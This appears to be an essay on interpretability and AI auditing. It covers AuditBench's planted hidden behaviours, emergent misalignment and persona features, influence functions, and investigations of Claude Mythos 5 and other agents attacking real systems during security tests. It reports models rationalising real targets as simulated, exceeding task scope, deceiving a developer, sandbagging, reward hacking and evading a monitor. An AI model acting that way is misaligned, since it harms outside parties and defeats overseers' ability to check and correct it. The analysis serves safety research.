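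*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT, an older language model from Google, using 100 random copies. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but the trained model was not significantly better than the random copies at any layer. A word such as "wonderful" already reveals a good deal about a review, and random layers preserve some of that information. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. Other probes estimated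 the coordinates of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random layers, so it seems to have learned some geography.

An ethnicity probe would probably work on a randomised copy of the lender's model too, because the applicant's surname is in the input. The engineer would learn more from the difference between the two probes, which measures what training added.

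Researchers can also randomise a single layer, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model. Each comparison tests something different, so they need to report which one they used. None of these controls can show which of two incompatible explanations is right if both fit the trained network and fail on random ones. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using more varied interventions and reporting every explanation that still fits.

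### The auditing game and AuditBench

Researchers can use random networks to test for false alarms. To measure how often investigators find something real, they can plant a behaviour in a model without telling the investigators what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in March 2025 in an "auditing game". They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective connected with reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the system that grades a model in training without doing what its developers want. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the objective.

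This was encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The game is also hard to repeat, since people who know the answer cannot play again. In a later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models were trained to perform below their actual ability on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test they could run many times, so they built 56 models and used an AI agent to investigate them. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into some models using 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and into others using 40,000 invented documents that described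 it.

Many of the resulting models revealed their planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them to hide it. One method trained the model on examples of good concealment. The other, called KTO, also penalised examples of confession, and it worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

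With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box:

| Available to the investigator | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with helper | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without it, the same three black-box techniques did no better than chat. The investigator often ignored the techniques, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. So part of the advantage came from the helper rather than from the black-box evidence itself.

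White-box tools helped on some models. They included sparse autoencoders, steering, the logit lens and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models trained with KTO, the investigator's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

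One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with text completion and the helper. The sparse autoencoder helped because the investigator got ideas for questions from features for AI governance and criticism of government. Another model gave exclusively positive feedback, but only to people from Anthropic. White-box tools did not help the investigator find this behaviour. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, however, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies.

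A tool can also provide the right evidence without leading to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty was harmful because they often admitted to faults they did not have.

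These results favour black-box tools for an AI investigator of this ability, but that advantage may shrink as investigators improve. The benchmark also measures hits much better than false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. If an auditor gave the lender ten possible faults, at most one of them real, the engineer would have a lot of checking to do.

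### Insecure code and misaligned personas

Researchers sometimes know exactly what they changed in a model's training but don't expect the result. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, which the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to write code with security holes. The models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved. This is called emergent misalignment.

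Betley and colleagues varied the training data to find out what caused the change. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The security holes alone therefore cannot explain the change. It seems to depend on the examples showing an assistant giving people harmful code without a good reason.

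The loss of safety training during fine-tuning cannot fully explain emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect was about as strong when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

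Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning. They kept about 1,000 features that had become much more active and steered the model along each of them. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment, and several seemed to represent disreputable characters. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them.

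Wang and colleagues selected these features partly by their steering effects, so those effects are not independent confirmation. Better evidence is that the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes indicated misalignment before the models' answers did. Some reasoning models they had rewarded for giving bad advice also wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number that carries little information about how to behave, so these models probably drew on a character they had already learned to represent.

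*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests that idea by extracting the persona directions before the model becomes misaligned and comparing them with matched random directions. This timing makes the directions less likely to be just a result of the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering along a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The persona plausibly came from such stories, but they would have to train a model without them to show this.

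Wang and colleagues found that further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. When they rewarded models for cheating on real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Betley and colleagues could train new models on different data because their datasets were small. Nobody can retrain a large language model once for each document it has read. Influence functions estimate what would happen without retraining. Let θ be the trained weights, z a training example, L(z, θ) the model's loss on that example, and f(θ) the output of interest, such as the log probability of "refuse". If z received a little extra weight ε in training, f would change at the rate

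df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, the gradient of the loss, gives the strength and direction of the example's pull on the weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. Multiplying by the inverse of H therefore converts the pull into a shift in the weights, and the first term converts that shift into a change in the output. With n training examples, removing z means setting ε to −1/n.

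We can check the estimate on a model with a single weight, θ. Suppose training minimizes the squared error between θ and the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which sets θ to their average, 4. For the example 10, the formula gives a rate of 10 − 4 = 6, so removing that example should change θ by −6/5, or −1.2. The other four numbers average 2.5, so the real change is −1.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it is a straight-line approximation and gets less accurate as the change gets larger.

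Language models need further approximations. For a model with 810 million weights, H has about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply the method to models of that size or larger, using a compressed version of H. It checked the estimates against another calculation of how the trained weights should respond to an example, rather than by retraining. The models it studied were smaller than the AI assistant whose answers they were meant to help explain, and the patterns of influence varied a lot with model size, so the study could not establish how far its conclusions applied to the assistant.

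In a stricter test, researchers train many copies of a model on random subsets of the data, use the influence scores to predict how each copy's output should differ, and compare the predictions with the real outputs. Other tests check whether a method can find the document that contains a fact the model has stated. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the tests give conflicting results. BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, beats gradient-based methods on some of them and loses on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that influence estimates for language models correspond only weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting examples.

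Removing one example at a time can also miss the cause. The lender's staff rejected nearly everyone from one district for twenty years, so if one of those decisions had been removed, the model would still have learned the same pattern from the rest. The same problem arises with the applicant whose low income and bankruptcy were each enough for a refusal. The engineer should leave out the whole group of decisions and retrain, which is practical if the lender only fine-tuned an existing model.

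Even if an investigator found the right examples, reading them might not explain anything. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had the resulting misaligned model write sequences of numbers, and trained another model on those sequences. The second model could still become misaligned after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. An investigator could identify the sequences as the cause by retraining without them, but she would see only numbers if she read them.

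### From planted causes to unplanned ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. The association between surnames and ethnicity in the lender's model would have come from its original training on a wide range of text, and the model may use it for many other purposes. The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it easier to find. A model that has learned from documents about itself will readily write another such document, which is probably why text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on those models. Text completion was much less useful on models that had learned from conversations.

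Other differences make planted behaviours harder to find. The AuditBench models were specifically trained to deny their planted behaviours, whereas an accidental fault may be easy to see. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and did not hide it. Success rates on planted behaviours are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what investigators would achieve with real ones. Averaged over all the tools, these rates ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of AuditBench models to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a future model will resemble.

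Low detection rates matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden behaviour, and an audit would find it 22% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to only about 8%.

An answer key can also omit real behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had before they trained it. An investigator who reported one of these would have been right about the model, but the benchmark would have marked the answer wrong.

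Emergent misalignment is a better guide to accidental failures, because researchers planted the bad advice but not the persona. Wang and colleagues found the persona by comparing activations, which is good evidence that white-box methods can uncover a mechanism nobody designed. But they had the model from before and after the change, knew which data had caused it, and could make more misaligned models as needed. When a commercial model misbehaves, its developer may have changed many things at once, and has to work out which of them mattered before making such a clean comparison.

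## Investigating why a real system misbehaved

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked strangers' computer systems during a security exercise that should have had no connection to the internet. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the investigators had no known cause to check their explanations against. They had a transcript of almost 1,900 actions and could run the model again.

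Anthropic's first explanation was essentially that the model had made a mistake. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and its chain of thought regularly called the internet a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. On this account, the incident was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, and the main remedy would be to isolate the exercise properly from the internet.

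A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic suspected "motivated reasoning" but did not yet know whether the model had worked out that the internet was real. It withdrew the July explanation on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it is willing to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

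The chain of thought alone could not have settled the matter, because it fits at least three explanations. Mythos 5 may have been honestly mistaken. Its pursuit of the task may have distorted how it read the evidence, so that it believed the internet was simulated without good reason. Or it may have internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. Good evidence should correct an honest mistake. If the model was pretending, researchers might find traces of that in its activations.

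### Evidence that the model explained away

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, meaning the text returned when the model ran a command or opened a web page. Each copy saw one output without the rest of the transcript and judged whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model clearly described the output as real in its chain of thought in only three cases, about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in 27%.

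So Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but its bias was smaller than the gap suggests. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the incident had to think of the question itself. That model also had good reason to expect a simulation, because its prompt ruled out internet access and a well-made simulation produces realistic outputs.

That reason should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each realistic output it sees is twice as likely if the internet is real as if it is simulated. If the outputs are independent, ten of them change the odds that the internet is real from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. In practice they are not independent, because anyone who can fake one website convincingly can probably fake another, so the probability should still rise, but more slowly.

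Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. At around action 70, shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged it in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the attack took effect more than a thousand actions later. It then jumped to about 40% after a "compaction", in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary. This suggests that something in the accumulated text had been lowering the figure, although an earlier compaction had no such effect.

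The answers also depended on who seemed likely to read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic calls this effect small, but the evidence about the internet was the same in both conditions.

When the model conceded a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retreated in 56% of cases to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less without any new evidence. At least one of the two answers cannot have been an honest report of its belief. Even if the 5% was honest, a 5% chance of attacking a stranger is a good reason to stop.

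Anthropic found no sign in this evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, but did find signs of indifference. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and in five places it noted that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful in itself.

### Changing the evidence and the instructions

A poorly justified belief can still cause an action. To test whether the model's belief about the internet being real or fake did so, Anthropic resampled from edited versions of the transcript at two points: action 58, when the model was only exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. Some edits added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, and others added signs that it was fake.

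At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs with the evidence of realism, up from about 11% without it. It went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. The edits made no clear difference to its behaviour at action 58 either. If doubting that it was in a simulation were enough to hold the model back, it should have attacked less often when it expressed that doubt so much more often.

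One blunter edit did stop the model from continuing the attack by its original route in every run. The researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22% of runs, the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Evidence that the target was real therefore had some effect on Mythos 5, but the model seems to have gone ahead as long as the evidence left any room for a simulation. The July explanation was right that the question of simulation mattered, but it treated the model's appeal to simulation as a sincere mistake. That appeal looks more like an excuse that the model would give up only when it had to.

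Anthropic also suspected that the model carried on partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a message reminding it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder came last in the transcript, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern, which it calls a "momentum effect", in the other two incidents it examined in depth.

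The name suggests that the model continues because of its own earlier actions, but language models may also give more weight to whatever they read last. Inserting three turns of unrelated text after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations. If the intervening turns came unchanged from the original run, they would also show a model disregarding the reminder, and the resampled model might imitate that. Whatever the mechanism, an instruction given at the start of a task that runs for hours may have little effect by the end.

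### What the activations suggested

Testing the third account, that Mythos 5 wrote one thing and represented another, requires white-box evidence. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), Anthropic found that its natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the activations as representing something as real, though the model's nearby text expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one as having loaded.

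These readings are hard to interpret. The copies of Mythos 5 classified most of the tool outputs as real, and the NLA's verbalizer could have done the same by itself. "A real payment page" might also mean only that the page worked. Before treating the 44 descriptions as hidden doubts, a researcher would want to know how often the word "real" appears in the NLA's descriptions from simulated exercises.

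The second tool, the template lens (T-lens), did have a comparison. It measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The difference is small, and a model can represent uncertainty about many things besides whether the internet is real.

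Anthropic also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if at least ten tokens had such descriptions in at least three of five readings. Anthropic notes that these phrases may have a benign explanation: they may just describe the text, since the model was arguing that its situation was simulated and would probably have then continued the task. Anthropic treats the white-box results as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented.

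### Which methods Anthropic trusts

Anthropic trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability tools, whose results depend on implementation details and leave more room for interpretation. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

This ranking is surprising, since the July mistake came from believing a chain of thought. Familiarity with a kind of evidence does not make it reliable, and both favoured methods assume that the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. Follow-up answers also changed with the wording of the question. The most persuasive results in the investigation come from comparing what the model wrote or did under different conditions. These comparisons treat its statements as data, so they do not require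 the statements to be true. Anthropic says it has most confidence in comparisons between conditions because language models graded most of the outputs, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions equally.

The same false account that misled people in July could also have misled an automated monitor. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. With the chain of thought included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the mentions of a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. Access to the written reasoning made the monitor less effective in this case, although developers usually expect it to help.

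### Similar conduct with different causes

Two other models attacked real systems in exercises built by the same outside partner. One was an unreleased research model that Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. It used roughly 50,000 tokens to investigate whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. Its evidence was mixed, but it too favored the convenient answer. Separate copies judged 66% of its observations to be signs of a real system, while the model counted only 31% that way in its own reasoning. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays.

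This model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but the original run may have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the transcript alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the model backs off once it learns the truth. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

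The cause of the stopping is fairly clear, unlike with Mythos 5. Replacing the company's name with an invented one reduced the rate from 5.5% to zero. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real raised the rate to 100%, compared with 14% for a neutral opening. When Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline. Part of the problem was therefore that the model could otherwise neither finish the task nor leave it.

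Anthropic found that this model also admitted at least some bias every time a researcher pointed it out. That is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since the question described the bias and a model may agree just to be accommodating. But not every model accepts such a suggestion. In one comparison, Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript only about 23% of the time.

The other model, Claude Opus 4.7, never claimed to be in a simulation. It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and recognised that it was real. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. A researcher who looked only at the models' actions might give Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 the same diagnosis, but different edits changed their behaviour. Anthropic measured how often Opus 4.7 acted on the company's systems after each edit:

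| Edit to the transcript | Any action on the real system | More than reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message to the model forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more proof that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour, because the model already treated it as real. Clear signs that it had no permission did change its behaviour. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given it, it always answered that nobody had. The model needed to check whose permission it had, so teaching it to recognise real websites would not have fixed the problem.

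In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It then tried eight times to abandon the task before the session ended, but the command for doing so did not work. None of its reasoning mentioned a simulation. Anthropic has studied this case less closely and considers it less worrying.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's 5 November report about Anthropic is separate from this investigation and concerns the company's use of AI in its own research.

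### The second Mythos 5 incident

In July, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software developer during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, so a configuration error could not explain the incident. In August, AISI was more cautious than Anthropic had been. Its researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

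AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the resampling results. When Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people, the model attacked in 13% of runs instead of 83%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of runs, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%. Anthropic again attributed this to momentum, saying the model became convinced from its own progress notes that it was on the right path.

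Mythos 5 was also far more likely to attack than other models given the same starting point. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports attack rates of 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. The situation alone therefore cannot explain the attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) studied simulated copies of the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. It therefore had the information it needed to recognise the harm, but it may not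 have been considering that harm when it attacked, because the question itself may have prompted the thought.

AISI also edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate did not fall. This seems to conflict with the drop from 83% to 13% that Anthropic found. Timing could explain the difference, since AISI's summary described a run already in progress, and Anthropic's warning worked only before the attack began. The wording also differed, as AISI stated a fact about the target while Anthropic spelled out the possible harm.

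According to The Indian Express, Mythos 5 wrongly argued that real targets were simulated but never made the opposite mistake. Carelessness alone should sometimes produce errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests a bias. That bias need not come from a drive to finish the task. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

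Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a model could excuse anything it did in a test by writing that nothing in the test was real.

This problem complicates comparisons with newer models. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and counted severely harmful actions, such as breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether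 newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better, as o3 and o4-mini did, because it thinks someone is grading its conduct, or it may behave worse because it thinks its victims are imaginary. An experiment on this effect would have to vary the two beliefs separately.

### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

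In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had done it to steal the solutions to a benchmark. In August, METR published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It said the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key.

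METR had more than a single transcript to study, because about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But the agents were reading one another's messages, so a thousand agents giving the same reason is much weaker evidence than the same reason appearing in a thousand independent runs. METR also depended on OpenAI for access. METR's word "seemed" is about as strong a claim as such evidence can support. Stated aims can mislead, as the talk of self-preservation did in the blackmail experiments.

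Resampling could test the two motives. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, giving them its code at the start should make the attack less common, whereas agents that wanted the answers would still have a reason to attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives.

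### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic tried to trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to its training and could not find a single root cause. It first built 12 scenarios that tempted models to reason their way around a rule, ran each five times per model, and had a language model score the bias from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. But most older models scored worse than Mythos 5. Opus 4.6 was among the worst, yet it took severely harmful actions in only 21% of runs of the simulated exercise, so biased reasoning, as this test measures it, cannot explain why Mythos 5 was so much more harmful than the rest.

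Training also did not seem to reward the bias. In the stage where models learn by trial and reward, mild forms of it appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early episodes and 2.0% of its late ones, whereas a rewarded bias should have become more common. In about one episode in 4,000, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that a website or application was fake. These episodes came mostly from tasks in which it operated a computer through its screen, some of which had no working solution. The episodes closely resemble the incident, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than most recent models did, but they also became less common during training.

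Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces the bias. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early environments that taught the model to respect limits and accept failure, and one without them. It released the second, which employees found more usable. In a later experiment, it took a copy from midway through training and trained it with a wider set of such environments. This copy had a median bias score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model and 6 at the point where the two diverged. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the environments out was a mistake. Because the experiment changed the training itself, it supports the claim that adding these environments reduces the bias, but it doesn't show that their absence caused it.

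Another hypothesis is that models learned recklessness from training tasks in which they could cheat. To test this, Anthropic trained a version of Opus on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. Cheating in training can evidently produce this kind of behavior, but Mythos 5 was one of the eight, so the experiment does not show that cheating led to its own attack.

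Harmless habits can be much easier to trace. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had generalised from other training tasks whose prompts did mention one. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model from before it picked up these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again. The odd phrase "the reviewer" pointed to the tasks that had taught it, but "This is a simulation" can't be traced in the same way because it is true of a great many of the environments in which Anthropic's models learn.

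## What research groups aim to explain, and how their aims changed

Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigations like those of the Mythos 5 incidents, but its original aim was to fully understand neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this aim as breaking networks down into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts produce behaviour. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) presented the team's work at that time as a foundation for this project. The first obstacle was superposition, and another was scaling the methods up to large models.

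Plans and forecasts like these are evidence of what researchers thought they could explain, but they are not neutral, because companies also publish them to recruit staff and attract money. It therefore helps to compare them with what happened next.

### Amodei's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a date for a more modest version of the aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that many of AI's risks come from its opacity. If developers cannot see why a model acts as it does, they cannot rule out that it will deceive people or seek power. Watching its behaviour is an unreliable check, since a deceptive model may behave well. Opacity also prolongs the argument over whether such dangers are real, because nobody can catch a model planning a deception.

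Amodei wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which would very probably find a wide range of faults. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He wanted other companies to invest more in interpretability. He also wanted governments to restrict chip exports to China, because he thought this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use some of that time to work on interpretability.

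Amodei's confidence came from then-recent results, including circuit tracing and the auditing game in which most teams found a planted objective. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean that 3% or less had been found.

The target is hard to assess because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and nobody can list all of a model's problems to check whether a method finds most of them. Researchers can instead plant behaviours in models and measure how often a method finds them. In AuditBench, an AI investigator found the planted behaviours in 22% to 51% of runs on average, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. White-box tools often added little. A more capable investigator might do better. But Anthropic found the white-box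 results inconclusive when it investigated Mythos 5, even though it already knew what the model had done and which transcript to examine. Finding an unknown problem in a new model is harder. On the published evidence, Anthropic had not reached its target by the end of 2026.

Anthropic has made some progress towards a general scan of AI models for problems. The Decoder reports that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model recognized it was being tested but had not written this down. Developers now use interpretability tools to look for specific problems in commercial models, which is much narrower than a general scan.

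The word "most" is also imprecise. If one model in ten has a serious hidden fault and a scan finds 60% of such faults with no false alarms, a model that passes the scan still has about a 4% chance of having a fault. If the scan finds 90%, the chance is about 1%.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now works directly on problems it thinks people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

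One reason was that the team was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious approach, both in its own work and in other people's. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations imperfectly, and the team saw no sign that this would change. When researchers disabled part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made causal experiments hard to interpret. Models had also become harder to study. A circuit diagram covers one forward pass, but a reasoning model may make thousands of passes before it answers, picking a token with some randomness at each one. A single token, such as "wait", may change the course of the rest of the reasoning. The team did not know how to reverse-engineer a computation like that.

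The other, more encouraging reason was that researchers could now study real examples of problems that had once been hypothetical, because newer models recognised tests, cheated on tasks and showed other behaviour relevant to safety. The team had also seen partial understanding prove useful. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for test recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this case because such simple steering did better than more complex methods.

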